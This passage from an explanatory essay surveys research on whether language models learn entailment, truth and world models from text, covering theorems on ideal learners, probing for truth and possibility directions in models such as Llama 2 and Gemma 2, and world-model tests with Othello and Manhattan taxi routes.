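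Merrill and colleagues call a language strongly transparent if every expression has the same value wherever it occurs, as "2+6" does in arithmetic. They prove that a learner can emulate all such languages. To represent "2+6", the learner goes through possible strings in a fixed order until it finds one with the same value. It will stop at the same string for "5+3", so that string's position in the order can represent both expressions. This method always finishes, but it is too slow to be practical.

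The proof fails when an expression's value depends on its context, as a variable's does. Imagine a language in which a short function checks whether a number $n$ is smaller than a secret number $M$, which may be infinite. The learner asks whether the function's result equals "True" for various values of $n$ up to 1,000, and the answer is always yes. These answers fit both an infinite $M$ and $M=1{,}001$, but the two languages differ from $n=1{,}001$ onwards. However many questions the learner asks before it stops, some finite $M$ just above the largest $n$ would have produced the same answers. Therefore, no learner can emulate every language in this family.

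The impossibility result is correct, but it is weaker evidence against learning from text than it first appears. An engineer who could run the function as often as she liked, but could not look up $M$, would be in the same position after 1,000 runs, because running the function still leaves her generalising from finitely many cases. The result also sets an extremely strict standard, under which one mistake in one context counts as failure. If $n$ has a known upper limit, the learner can find what it needs in a modest number of questions by repeatedly halving the range.

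The positive result is also limited. A learner that emulates arithmetic can group "2+6" with "5+3", but nothing in its numbered list connects them with eight coconuts. The theory also deals only with expressions whose values depend on nothing outside the text. In English, whether "the ferry sailed" is true depends on what the ferry did, and Merrill and colleagues suspect that this makes the learner's task harder or even impossible.

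### What follows from what

One sentence entails another if the second is true in every possible world in which the first is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves that such relations can be learned from text alone if its writers follow certain rules. The ideal model in the title is one that has learned the exact probability of every text.

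Their simplest authors pick each sentence at random from all the sentences they believe. If $[\![x]\!]$ is the set of possible worlds in which $x$ is true, and $p(xy)$ is the probability that a text begins with $x$ followed by $y$, then

$$[\![x]\!]\subseteq[\![y]\!]\iff p(xy)=p(xx).$$

The left side means that $x$ entails $y$. To see why the two sides are equivalent, suppose an author has just written $x$. She believes $x$, so she is as likely to write it again as to write any other sentence she believes. If $x$ entails $y$, she also believes $y$, so she is equally likely to write $x$ or $y$ next. If $x$ does not entail $y$, some authors believe $x$ but not $y$ and will never write $y$, so $y$ is less likely than $x$ to come next. The proof assumes that, for every possible world, there is some chance of an author who believes she lives in it.

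Real people don't pick sentences at random. The second theorem therefore assumes cooperative authors of the kind Grice described, who want to inform a reader without wasting words. With beliefs $w$, such an author produces a text $z$ with probability

$$p(z\mid w)\propto\exp\big(\alpha I(z;w)-c(z)\big),$$

where $I(z;w)$ is how much the text informs the reader about $w$, $c(z)$ is the effort of producing it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of information against effort. For these authors, $x$ entails $y$ if and only if

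$$\frac{p(xy)}{p(x\,\text{end})}=\frac{p(yy)}{p(y\,\text{end})},$$

where "end" marks the end of the text. Each side compares adding $y$ with stopping. On the right, $y$ merely repeats itself and conveys nothing new. If the left side has the same value, $y$ conveys nothing new after $x$ either, so the reader could already have inferred it.

Counting sentences would be a poor way to use this equation. Four-word sentences would require a text of about $10^{10}$ sentences, roughly the size of GPT-3's training text, and ten-word sentences would require about ten million times as many. A model would instead have to estimate the probabilities of sentences it had never seen.

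Real models can do this to some extent. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used models from GPT-2 to Llama 2 to compute a score from the equation for pairs of sentences. On the general collections of sentence pairs, the score separated entailment from non-entailment better than chance, and generally did so better in models that were better at predicting text. But the theory predicts that an entailed sentence is an unlikely continuation, because it is redundant, and in these tests it was a likely one. Only some special cases, such as sentences with "and" and "or", mostly followed the theory.

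The probable reason is that people repeat themselves. Merrill and colleagues found that between about 0.2% and 1.9% of the sentences they sampled, depending on the source, followed from the five sentences before them. They estimate that writers who always avoided redundancy would produce such a sentence at most about once in 100,000. The experiment therefore supports the claim that text carries information about entailment, but not the proof's account of how it does so. The labelled examples were needed to interpret the score correctly, since a researcher who had only the theory would have read it backwards.

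Entailments hold in fiction as well as in factual writing, so learning them perfectly would not be enough to tell what is real. The theorems also require only that authors believe what they write, so an ideal model of such authors would capture what follows from each belief but not which beliefs are correct.

### How a sense of truth can arise without labels

Text contains one kind of evidence about truth because authors differ in reliability. A page with one false statement is more likely than other pages to contain another. A model that tracks how reliable the current author seems can therefore predict the next statement better, even when no statements are labelled true or false.

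Suppose that half of all authors are reliable and make true statements 95% of the time, while the other half are right only 50% of the time. Before reading anything by an author, the chance that her next statement is true is the average of the two, 72.5%. If her first two statements are true, Bayes' rule gives the probability that she is reliable:

$$P(\text{reliable}\mid\text{two true})=\frac{0.5\times0.95^2}{0.5\times0.95^2+0.5\times0.50^2}\approx0.78$$

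The chance that the third statement is true then rises to

$$0.78\times0.95+0.22\times0.50\approx0.85.$$

One false statement has a stronger effect in the other direction. If the author's first statement is false, the chance that she is reliable falls from 50% to about 9%, and the chance that her next statement is true falls to about 54%.

This calculation assumes that the reader can already recognise a true statement. A model has to start from agreement between authors instead. Reliable authors tend to agree because a factual question, such as what the capital of France is, has one correct answer, while careless authors make different mistakes. The claims shared by authors who seem careful then help the model recognise other careful authors.

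Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models group authors into personas, which are clusters of authors who share features such as a formal style and certain beliefs. A model that has learned a truthful persona could apply it to a topic on which it has seen little reliable writing.

They tested this on Alpaca, a small chat model, with questions that invite popular misconceptions. Before Alpaca had written any of its answer, a probe (a simple classifier that detects a property from a model's internal activity) could predict somewhat better than chance whether the answer would be truthful. They then trained Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on others, about unrelated facts. Human raters judged 58% of its answers truthful, up from 32% before the training. Training on untruthful answers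 lowered the share to 7%. The same amount of training on ordinary quiz questions brought no improvement, so practice at answering questions does not explain the gain.

The evidence is suggestive but inconclusive. Many of the test questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer, and the model may partly have learned to disagree. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the score only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Untruthful training, however, lowered it to 31%.

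Joshi and colleagues used an artificial example to control where the persona came from. They invented authors who write equations, and gave each operator a correct and an incorrect meaning. In one version, two authors were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In the other, each author was right about different operators, so there was no generally truthful group. When the training data contained a truthful group, a probe could predict whether a small model's answer would be truthful, but it was less able to do so when there was no such group.

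Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, removed even the authors' names and styles. Each of their training texts consists of two facts, such as a country with its capital and a person with his nationality. With probability $\rho$ both facts are correct, and otherwise the generator replaces both answers with random ones. The first fact is thus a clue to whether the second will be correct. If there are very many possible answers, a model that uses the clue perfectly saves

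$$H_2(\rho)=-\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits when it predicts the second answer. The saving is a full bit when half the texts are correct, but only about 0.08 bits when 99% are.

A transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) with a single layer learned to use the clue. It first memorised the facts and later began to separate correct from incorrect texts. Ravfogel and colleagues worked out how it does this. When the model reads "France" and then "Paris", the answer it has recalled and the answer in the text partly cancel out, leaving a short vector. When it reads "Rome" instead, they do not cancel, and the vector is longer. The network then rescales the vector to a standard length. For a correct text, this magnifies everything else in the vector, including the model's prediction of the next answer, so the model is more confident after a correct answer than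 after an incorrect one.

This proves that a very simple network can develop a truth signal from prediction alone, without being taught to tell true from false. It does not establish whether the signals researchers have found in large models arise in the same way. As evidence that falsehoods cluster in real writing, Ravfogel and colleagues cite a collection of news articles in which two events from the same article were both marked "certain-false" about twice as often as chance would predict. But such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an article that correctly reports two cancelled sailings would count towards the clustering. The figure is therefore only indirect evidence about false statements.

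### An error that everyone shares

All of these mechanisms depend on differences between authors. In the one-layer model, the "true" answer for France is the answer that usually follows "France" in training. If the generator had consistently paired France with Rome, the same network would have treated "Paris" as the error.

Careful authors can agree on something false. For about three decades before 1956, textbooks said that humans have 48 chromosomes, but the correct number is 46. An ideal learner trained on the textbooks of 1950 would have found the most careful authors agreeing on 48. If an unknown author had written 46, the learner would have judged her careless and trusted her other statements less.

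The general argument needs no assumption about how the learner works. If two possible worlds $w$ and $w'$ would lead people to write exactly the same things with the same probabilities,

$$P(\text{text}\mid w)=P(\text{text}\mid w'),$$

then nothing in the text favours one over the other. The learner may still prefer one of them, for instance because it is simpler, but that preference does not come from the text.

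Few errors leave no conflicting evidence in the text. If the training text had also included raw counts from many laboratories, a sufficiently good learner might have noticed that 46 fitted them better. An error goes undetected only if the people who made it also adjusted, or never recorded, everything that would conflict with it.

Errors shared by a large group are more common than errors shared by everyone. Suppose a corpus contains two groups of authors who contradict each other about vaccines, and both groups write consistently and well. Training a model to predict this text rewards it for telling the groups apart, but not for working out which is right. The larger or more formal group may be the truthful one, but need not be. Training moved Alpaca toward truthful answers or away from them, depending on which answers the researchers supplied. On this evidence, a model can find the groups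 on its own and still depend on people, or on some test against the world, to learn which group to follow.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can also fail when every author is right. Suppose that a corpus contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and that 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears nowhere else in it. A standard statistical estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, uses the share of facts seen exactly once to predict how often the next one will be new:

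$$\frac{n_1}{N}=\frac{200}{1000}=20\%$$

About one in five new birthday statements would therefore be about someone whose birthday the learner had never seen. Birthdays follow no useful pattern, so the learner cannot work out the missing ones from the ones it has seen.

Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala used this estimate to derive a lower bound on error in their 2023 paper *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that things it gives a probability of 10% occur about 10% of the time. In the example, a calibrated model must give about 20% of its probability to birthdays that are not in its training text, because new ones turn up that often. Nearly all the unseen combinations of name and date it could generate are false, so it will generate false birthdays at a rate close to 20%, even though its training text contained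 no mistakes.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 paper by Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Vempala and Edwin Zhang, connects such errors with the ability to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Apart from some correction terms, the result is

$$\text{error rate in generating}\;\geq\;2\times\text{error rate in classifying}.$$

A model that cannot distinguish someone's real birthday from another plausible date will also give the wrong date when it has to supply one. The bound applies to base models, and a model can avoid it by answering "I don't know". Kalai and his co-authors argue that developers discourage this answer when they rank models by tests that give it no more credit than a wrong guess.

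## Experiments on telling the likely, the impossible and the false apart

Theorems about ideal learners do not show how well actual models make these distinctions. Researchers can test this by comparing the probabilities a model gives to different sentences, or by looking for a distinction in its internal activity. For some sentences, the two methods give opposite results about what the model can tell apart.

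### Four ways to bake a cake

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) wrote 70 items for *Shades of Zero*. Each item begins with an ordinary activity, such as "baking a cake inside", and has a different ending for each modal category.

They checked the categories on people first. In one experiment, 149 participants sorted the phrases into probable, improbable, impossible and "nonsense", a plainer word for inconceivable. In another, 50 people used a slider from 0 to 100 to rate how likely each event was.

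| Category | Ending | Answers that matched the researchers' label | Average likelihood rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable | an oven | 96% | 92.2 |
| Improbable | an airfryer | 55% | 45.6 |
| Impossible | a freezer | 63% | 5.0 |
| Inconceivable | a sigh | 83% | 4.2 |

Guessing would have matched the label 25% of the time. Most mismatches were with a neighbouring category. For example, people called improbable events probable 36% of the time, and impossible ones nonsense 24% of the time. The labels are therefore a fairly rough standard for judging a model.

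The ratings for impossible and inconceivable events did not differ statistically, even though people could usually sort them correctly. People must therefore use something other than likelihood to tell the two apart. They may reject an inconceivable event without judging how likely it is, much as a program for finding square roots rejects the word "dog" without calculating anything. Hu and colleagues consider this plausible but do not claim to have shown it.

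For the models they measured surprisal, which is high when a model did not expect the words that follow. If the ending $c$ consists of $m$ tokens and $p$ is the beginning of the phrase, its average surprisal is

$$S(c\mid p)=-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P(c_j\mid p,c_1,\dots,c_{j-1}).$$

Suppose a model gives the two tokens of an ending probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. With logarithms to base 2, their surprisals are 1 and 3, and the average is 2. Averaging keeps longer endings from scoring as more surprising just because they have more tokens. The researchers also put a full stop after each ending, because without one "washing your hair with applause" could continue "playing on a speaker in the bathroom" and make sense.

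In all five neural networks tested, from a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters to a Llama 3 model with 70 billion, average surprisal rose from probable to improbable to impossible to inconceivable endings. It was highest for ungrammatical endings such as "baking a cake inside grasp". Rare words do not explain this order, because the inconceivable endings were more common in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens of text than the probable, improbable or impossible ones. A program that only counted word sequences in that collection could not separate these four categories, so the networks had learned more than which words often follow each other.

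The models' probabilities separate impossible from inconceivable events, while people's likelihood ratings do not. This does not mean that the models are better judges of likelihood, since their probabilities depend on the wording as well as the event. A person who rated both events zero might still be more surprised to read "inside a sigh" than "inside a freezer", since cakes and freezers appear in the same recipes. Hu and colleagues point out that "dragon" is a very likely next word after "The wizard plucked a scale from his fire-breathing", even though dragons do not exist.

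### When an impossible word fits the topic

*Event knowledge in large language models* (Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues, 2022) tested five models, from BERT to the 30-billion-parameter MPT, on pairs of sentences that contain the same words in a different order. When one version was impossible, as in "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher", the models gave the possible version a higher score in 93% to 98% of pairs. When both were possible, as in "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny", they scored the likelier one higher in only 74% to 84% of pairs.

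People's average ratings favoured the expected sentence in every laptop pair and in 95% of the nanny pairs. The perfect score is partly due to how participants were selected, because Kauf and colleagues excluded anyone who did not rate the possible laptop sentences at least one point higher than the impossible ones on a seven-point scale. The average gap between people's ratings of the two sentences was also about half as large for the nanny pairs as for the laptop pairs.

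Larger models did better on the nanny pairs, but wording still affected the scores. The scores were largely consistent when the researchers put a sentence into the passive, but less so when they replaced its words with synonyms, as in "The instructor purchased the computer". Synonyms leave the event nearly unchanged, so a score that measured only plausibility should hardly change.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a word's fit with the topic can lead a language model to give an impossible sentence a higher probability than a possible one. One test sentence begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and has five endings. "Doctor" is the typical ending. "Patient" and "guest" are also possible, but only "patient" is related to the topic. "Medication" and "stamp" are impossible, though "medication" fits the topic very well. A model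 gets a pair right if it gives the possible sentence the higher probability, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the range of scores for dozens of base models on 154 English sentence pairs of each kind.

| Possible ending | Against an unrelated impossible ending ("stamp") | Against a related impossible ending ("medication") |
|---|---|---|
| Typical ("doctor") | 95.5–100% | 85.8–98.1% |
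| Unusual but related ("patient") | 87.1–98.7% | 69.0–79.4% |
| Unusual and unrelated ("guest") | 68.4–84.5% | 16.8–42.6% |

In the hardest comparison, every model did worse than chance. Gemma 2 9B, which had chosen the doctor over the stamp every time, scored lowest. The results in Mandarin were similar, and no model got more than half of the hardest pairs right.

Larger size and further training did not help on the hardest comparison either. Michaelov and colleagues tested the Pythia models, which range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters and come with copies saved during training. The models improved on most comparisons as they trained, but never rose above chance on the hardest one. After training, the largest model scored 100% on pairs like doctor and stamp, and 29% on pairs like guest and medication.

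Michaelov and colleagues suggest that the models may rely on what is typical and on which words go together, not on knowledge of the world. Their reliance on typicality and word association is well supported, but this doesn't show that they lack knowledge of the world. A model trained to predict text should expect "medication" in a sentence about a cure, and "guest" would be a strange word there even to a reader who knows that guests can discover things. The result shows that sentence probability is a poor measure of whether an event is possible. A model's internal activity could still distinguish possible from impossible events, even if that distinction doesn't determine which word the model expects.

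The word "impossible" also means different things in these experiments. In every impossible sentence that Michaelov and colleagues used, a lifeless thing does something only a living thing can do. Lepori and colleagues class such sentences as inconceivable, along with the example of the cake inside a sigh. The below-chance scores therefore do not show how a model would treat the example of the cake in the freezer, which breaks a law of physics but names a physical object where the sentence needs one.

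### Looking for the distinction inside a model

As a model reads a sentence, each of its layers produces a new vector for every token. Lepori and colleagues looked for directions in these vectors that correspond to differences between modal categories, using the items that Hu and colleagues had written. To find the direction that separates probable from impossible events, they proceeded as follows:

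1. They took two sentences that differ only in their ending, such as the cake in the oven and the cake in the freezer.
2. They ran the model on each sentence separately and recorded its vector at the final full stop, by which point it had read everything.
3. They subtracted the vector for the impossible sentence from the vector for the probable one.
4. They repeated this for the other items and averaged the results.

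If $r_i^{+}$ and $r_i^{-}$ are the two vectors for item $i$, the modal difference vector is

$$\bar v=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(r_i^{+}-r_i^{-}\right).$$

A single difference reflects everything that distinguishes the two sentences, including that ovens are hot and freezers are cold. Such details vary from item to item, so averaging the differences tends to cancel them out and keep whatever the probable sentences have in common. For example, if three items gave the differences $(2,3)$, $(2,-4)$ and $(2,1)$, the average would be $(2,0)$.

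To classify a new pair, the researchers multiplied each sentence's vector by $\bar v$, component by component, and added up the products. They classified the sentence with the larger total as the more probable one. In the small example, a sentence at $(1.5,4)$ gets a total of 3 and one at $(0.5,6)$ gets 1, so the method labels the first probable and the second impossible.

Lepori and colleagues made a separate vector for each of the six pairs of categories. They chose the layer by repeatedly building a vector from four-fifths of the items and testing it on the rest.

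They then tested the vectors on sentences that other researchers had written, to see whether the vectors worked on more than baking and hair-washing. Some of these sentences describe biological impossibilities, such as "Someone is about to be born with 2 wings". Others were the laptop sentences and the sentences about related and unrelated words.

In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the vectors did at least as well as sentence probability for every pair of categories tested, and sometimes far better. They were also reliable on both the trick sentences that use word order, like the laptop sentences, and those that use related words, like the one about the cure. Sentence probability was systematically misleading on the second kind. The models included Gemma 2 9B, which had the lowest score in the hardest comparison.

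As one control, the researchers also tested the directions along which the models' activity varies most when they read ordinary text, picking whichever best separated each pair of categories. These directions also did well on the sentences with misleading related words, though not on the laptop sentences. Success on one tricky set is therefore weak evidence that a direction has anything to do with possibility. The modal difference vectors worked on several different sets, which is much better evidence.

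The two sets of results may conflict less than they seem to. A model assigns "medication" a probability before it processes the word, whereas Lepori and colleagues took their vectors after a model had processed the whole sentence. A model could therefore give the word a high probability because it fits the topic, and represent the sentence as impossible only after processing the word.

Results were mixed for models below 2 billion parameters. The vectors were worse than sentence probability at separating probable sentences from inconceivable ones. They were derived from phrases such as "inside a sigh", which uses an abstract thing where a physical one is needed, but were tested on sentences about laptops buying teachers. Lepori and colleagues infer that the smaller models have no single direction that covers both kinds of mistake.

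The 2-billion-parameter threshold is approximate. The models below it were four GPT-2 models and the 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and OLMo-2, and the smallest model above it was Gemma 2 2B. The GPT-2 models are also much older than the others and were trained on far less text, so the groups differ in more than size.

The distinctions also appeared in the same order during training, from early to late layers, and from small to large models. The first was between inconceivable sentences and the rest, followed by probable versus impossible, probable versus improbable, and finally improbable versus impossible. Using surprisal, Hu and colleagues had also found that the distinction between improbable and impossible emerged last during training.

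Preschoolers have trouble with the same distinction. They can tell impossible events from ordinary ones but often say that an improbable event, such as singing "Jingle Bells" at a birthday party, could not happen. Hu and colleagues note the similarity but do not claim that models develop as children do. A simpler explanation is that many kinds of learners pick up large differences before small ones.

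### Staying awake for five days

Lepori and colleagues tested whether the vectors could predict how much people disagree about what is possible. They measured each sentence's position along three of the vectors, then fitted a statistical model that used these three numbers to predict the share of people who would choose each category. They tested the model on sentences left out of the fitting. The table shows some of its predictions for Gemma 2 9B, alongside predictions from sentence probability alone.

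| "Someone is about to ..." | People who said it was possible | Prediction from the modal vectors | Prediction from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 100% | 99% | 70% |
| clean a road | 97% | 94% | 62% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |

The researchers chose these examples as illustrations, but the vectors also matched people's answers better overall in three datasets. They outperformed sets of three numbers taken from random directions or from the general-purpose ones, so the advantage of having three numbers per sentence instead of one doesn't fully explain the result.

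The predictions about staying awake for five days show that a model can match human ratings without being right. In January 1964 Randy Gardner, a high-school student in San Diego, went 11 days without sleep, so five days is possible. A prediction of 100% would have been correct, but it would have fitted the ratings worse than 67% did. People know a great deal about cars, clouds and sleep, so their opinions are usually true. When they are wrong, a model still scores better on a test based on human ratings by agreeing with them. The score is therefore evidence of how well a model has learned human opinion, and only indirectly of whether it has the facts right.

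It is also unclear what some of the vectors represent. Lepori and colleagues compared sentences' positions along them with people's ratings of other properties. The vector between impossible and inconceivable correlated with how easily people could picture a sentence and whether it made them think of physical objects and places. The vector between improbable and impossible correlated with how likely the event was, how easily people could picture it, whether the sentence made sense, and how grammatical it was. This second vector matters most for judging whether something strange could really happen, and it is the hardest to interpret.

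### Readable but perhaps unused

A modal difference vector is a probe, and a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use. Information about possibility could be present in a model's activity as a by-product of something else, without affecting what the model writes.

A probe can also find a property that is hardly there. If each vector has 4,096 components, a flat boundary can separate almost any 4,097 points into any two groups, even if the groups were assigned at random. Perfectly sorting the few hundred sentences used to build the probe is therefore not evidence of the property, which is why tests on new sentences and comparisons with random directions are important.

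To find out whether a model uses a property, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether its output changes. Lepori and colleagues did this with 30 sentence beginnings and two models. As a model wrote, they added a modal difference vector, multiplied by five, to its activity at every token. After "Someone measured the furniture using a", Gemma 2 2B normally suggested a tape measure or a ruler. Its suggestions included a telescope and a microscope with the vector for impossible events, and "word" and "team" with the vector for inconceivable events.

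Other results were less convincing. After "Someone hit the ball with a", the vector for inconceivable events led Llama 3.2 3B to suggest a hammer, a bat and a club, all of which are possible. The researchers also measured surprisal, or how unexpected the new endings were under the same model without the vector. It rose as expected from improbable to impossible to inconceivable. But it would also rise if the vectors simply disrupted the model's writing, and some endings contained stray fragments of web-page code. Lepori and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, which seems right.

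Even perfect steering would show only that a direction can influence what a model writes, and the model might not use that direction when nobody interferes. Adding a large vector at every token may put the model into a state it would never reach by reading ordinary text.

### Directions for truth

A system that could perfectly judge what is possible could still mistake a false statement for a true one. For example, Canada could have a city called Chicago, but it does not. Some researchers have therefore looked for a direction in a model's activations that separates true statements from false ones.

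Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used simple statements that the models were very likely to know about, such as which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. One of their probes subtracts the average vector of the false statements, $\mu^{-}$, from the average vector of the true ones, $\mu^{+}$:

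$$\theta=\mu^{+}-\mu^{-}.$$

This is the same calculation that Lepori and colleagues later applied to modal categories, because the difference between two averages equals the average of the paired differences. Ravfogel and colleagues have since shown one way such a direction can arise from prediction alone.

Marks and Tegmark cite a critique of an earlier truth probe, which failed on statements containing the word "not". The probe had apparently learned to detect something that accompanies truth in simple statements but isn't truth itself.

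A probe that seems to detect truth might instead be detecting how probable a sentence is. In the largest model, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities and 0.95 for those about Spanish words. Adding "not" reverses the relation, and the correlations become −0.63 and −0.89. After "The city of Paris is not in", for example, the model assigns France the highest probability of any country, which makes the statement false. A probe that detected probability would therefore misclassify most of the negated statements.

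When Marks and Tegmark plotted the models' vectors, true and false statements fell into separate groups within most of their datasets, but the direction of separation was not always the same. In the 13-billion-parameter model, statements that one number is larger than another separated in the opposite direction from statements that one is smaller, while in the 70-billion-parameter model both separated in the same direction. Across the layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for statements about cities and for their negations were opposite at first, then at right angles, and finally the same.

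Marks and Tegmark suggest that the models represent both truth and something like close association, which links Paris with France whether or not the sentence contains "not". Suppose that a vector has only two components, one for truth and one for association:

| Statement | Truth | Association |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Japan | 1 | −1 |
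| Paris is not in France | −1 | 1 |

Subtracting false from true gives $(2,2)$ for the plain statements and $(2,-2)$ for the negated ones. These directions are at right angles, because $2\times2+2\times(-2)=0$. If association were three times as strong, they would be $(2,6)$ and $(2,-6)$, which point in nearly opposite directions. A probe built from the plain statements alone therefore mixes truth with association. For a probe built from both kinds, averaging the two directions gives $(2,0)$, which cancels association and leaves only truth.

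The explanation fits the pattern in the plots. It also means that a probe can rule out an alternative to truth only if its training examples separate the two. Negation separates truth from association, but other properties may still coincide with truth in both affirmative and negated statements.

There is better evidence that models use truth directions than that they use modal difference vectors. Marks and Tegmark gave a model two statements about cities, labelled TRUE or FALSE, and then had it label the statement that Chicago is in Canada. They also ran the model on the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, which makes the statement true. Then, for each token and layer separately, they copied the model's activity from the Toronto run into the Chicago run and measured how far this moved the answer towards TRUE.

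Copying had a strong effect at the name of the city, as one would expect, and where the model was about to give its answer. It also had a strong effect at the end of the statement and its punctuation mark, where Marks and Tegmark think the model stores a summary of whether the statement is true.

Unlike adding a large vector, this method inserts activity that the model produces when it reads a similar sentence. But the copied activity may contain other information about Toronto. Marks and Tegmark also changed the activity along the truth directions, and made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. This is good evidence that the model uses these directions when it has to label statements. They may matter much less when the model is writing a news report or a story and nobody has asked it whether anything is true.

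Probing requires access to a model's internal activity, so outsiders can probe only models whose parameters are public. Results from Llama 2 cannot establish how the closed models of 2026 represent truth. The comparison between 13 and 70 billion parameters suggests that larger models tend to represent truth more generally. If so, the newest models may have cleaner truth directions, and their developers are best placed to test this.

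### True in the story, true in the world

"Sherlock Holmes lived in Baker Street" is true in Conan Doyle's stories but false of the real Victorian London. It is also a very probable sentence, because its words are closely associated. None of the statements about cities, Spanish words and numbers is true in fiction but false in reality, so a probe built from them could be tracking either truth in the world or agreement with text the model has learned or is reading.

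To separate the two, an experimenter could use the novel in which an iron bridge falls, set in a town where the same bridge still stands. The experimenter would give a model the chapter and reliable information about the town, then record the model's activity for four statements.

| Statement | In the novel | In the town |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is made of iron | True | True |
| The bridge has fallen | True | False |
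| The bridge is still standing | False | True |
| The bridge is made of wood | False | False |

A probe that tracks truth in the world should group the first statement with the third, while one that tracks agreement with the story should group the first with the second. Only the second and third statements can therefore show which of the two a probe tracks. The experimenter would also have to vary the question, since the role a model is playing affects its answer. A model that keeps both facts available, and uses the right one when asked about the novel or the town, would be drawing a distinction that ordinary true-or-false statements cannot reveal.

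Modal difference vectors cannot replace this test. They might identify a dragon as impossible, but a bridge collapse is possible in both the novel and the town, so classifying it as possible does not show where it happened.

The simple statements used to find truth directions also leave out cases in which everyone is wrong. Marks and Tegmark chose uncontroversial facts so that a model's ignorance would not confuse the results, but this means that the true statements are also the ones nearly everybody accepts. In a model trained only on textbooks from 1950, a probe built from facts about cities might well classify the accepted but wrong count of 48 human chromosomes as true.

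## Tests in which the true laws are known, from board games to video

A test built from people's answers rewards a model for agreeing with people, even when they are wrong. Experimenters can avoid this by building a small world whose rules they know exactly, such as a board game, a street map or a screen of bouncing balls. They can then train a model on records of what happens there and check it against the rules. The check is hard to design because a model that has learned the rules and a model that has learned only what the records usually look like will agree on almost every ordinary case. The experimenter has to find cases where they would differ.

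### Othello

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players trap and flip each other's discs. Each game was a list of the squares played, and the moves were random but legal. The model, Othello-GPT, was not given the board or the rules. In new games, the move it ranked highest was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization does not explain this, because the error rate was 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began with the same one of the four possible opening moves.

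A probe that read the contents of the board from the model's internal activity got 1.7% of squares wrong at the best layer. The same kind of probe got about a quarter of the squares wrong on an untrained network. When the researchers altered the activity so that the probe's output showed one disc as flipped, the model's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

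So a model trained only on strings of symbols can build and use a representation of the world they describe. Othello is an easy case, though, because every game in the training data obeyed the rules and the list of moves completely determines the board.

### A street map with flyovers

Counting legal moves is a weak test of whether a model has learned a game's rules. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of Connect 4 on a board seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high, where two players drop discs until the board is full. Columns are so rarely full that a program picking them at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

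For their main experiment, they took the start and end points of real taxi trips in Manhattan, computed routes on a map of 4,580 intersections, and wrote each route as a list of compass directions. They trained one model on the shortest routes, a second on routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third on random walks through the streets. All three gave a legal next turn nearly 100% of the time. For new pairs of start and destination, the model trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route in 97% of cases.

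The researchers then compared pairs of routes. A model that has learned the map should allow the same continuations after two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination, and different continuations after routes that lead to different corners. A model with a perfect map would score 1 on each comparison in the table. The last column gives the share of trips that remained legal and reached the destination when the researchers replaced about one in ten of the model's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

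| Training routes | Same position treated alike | Different positions told apart | Trips completed with detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 0.20 | 6% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | about 100% |

Even when the researchers changed only one turn in a hundred, the model trained on shortest routes completed just 66% of its trips.

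The researchers also drew the street map that the models' routes implied. Their program kept the real intersections and added a false street only when it could not otherwise fit a route onto the map. The map for the random-walk model, which had the best scores of the three, included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need flyovers to cross others. As a control, the researchers put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model made errors. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional random errors do not explain the model's false streets.

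The models trained on shortest routes had no examples of a taxi leaving its best route, which probably explains much of their trouble with detours. Othello models showed the same pattern. One trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers forced moves on it, while one trained on random games continued almost perfectly. The two training sets also differed greatly in size, so randomness may not fully explain the difference. Still, expert games and efficient routes leave out most of what the rules allow, and reporting bias leaves similar gaps in human writing.

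### Orbits without gravity

In the early seventeenth century, Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well. Newton later explained the orbits with a law that also covers falling apples and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

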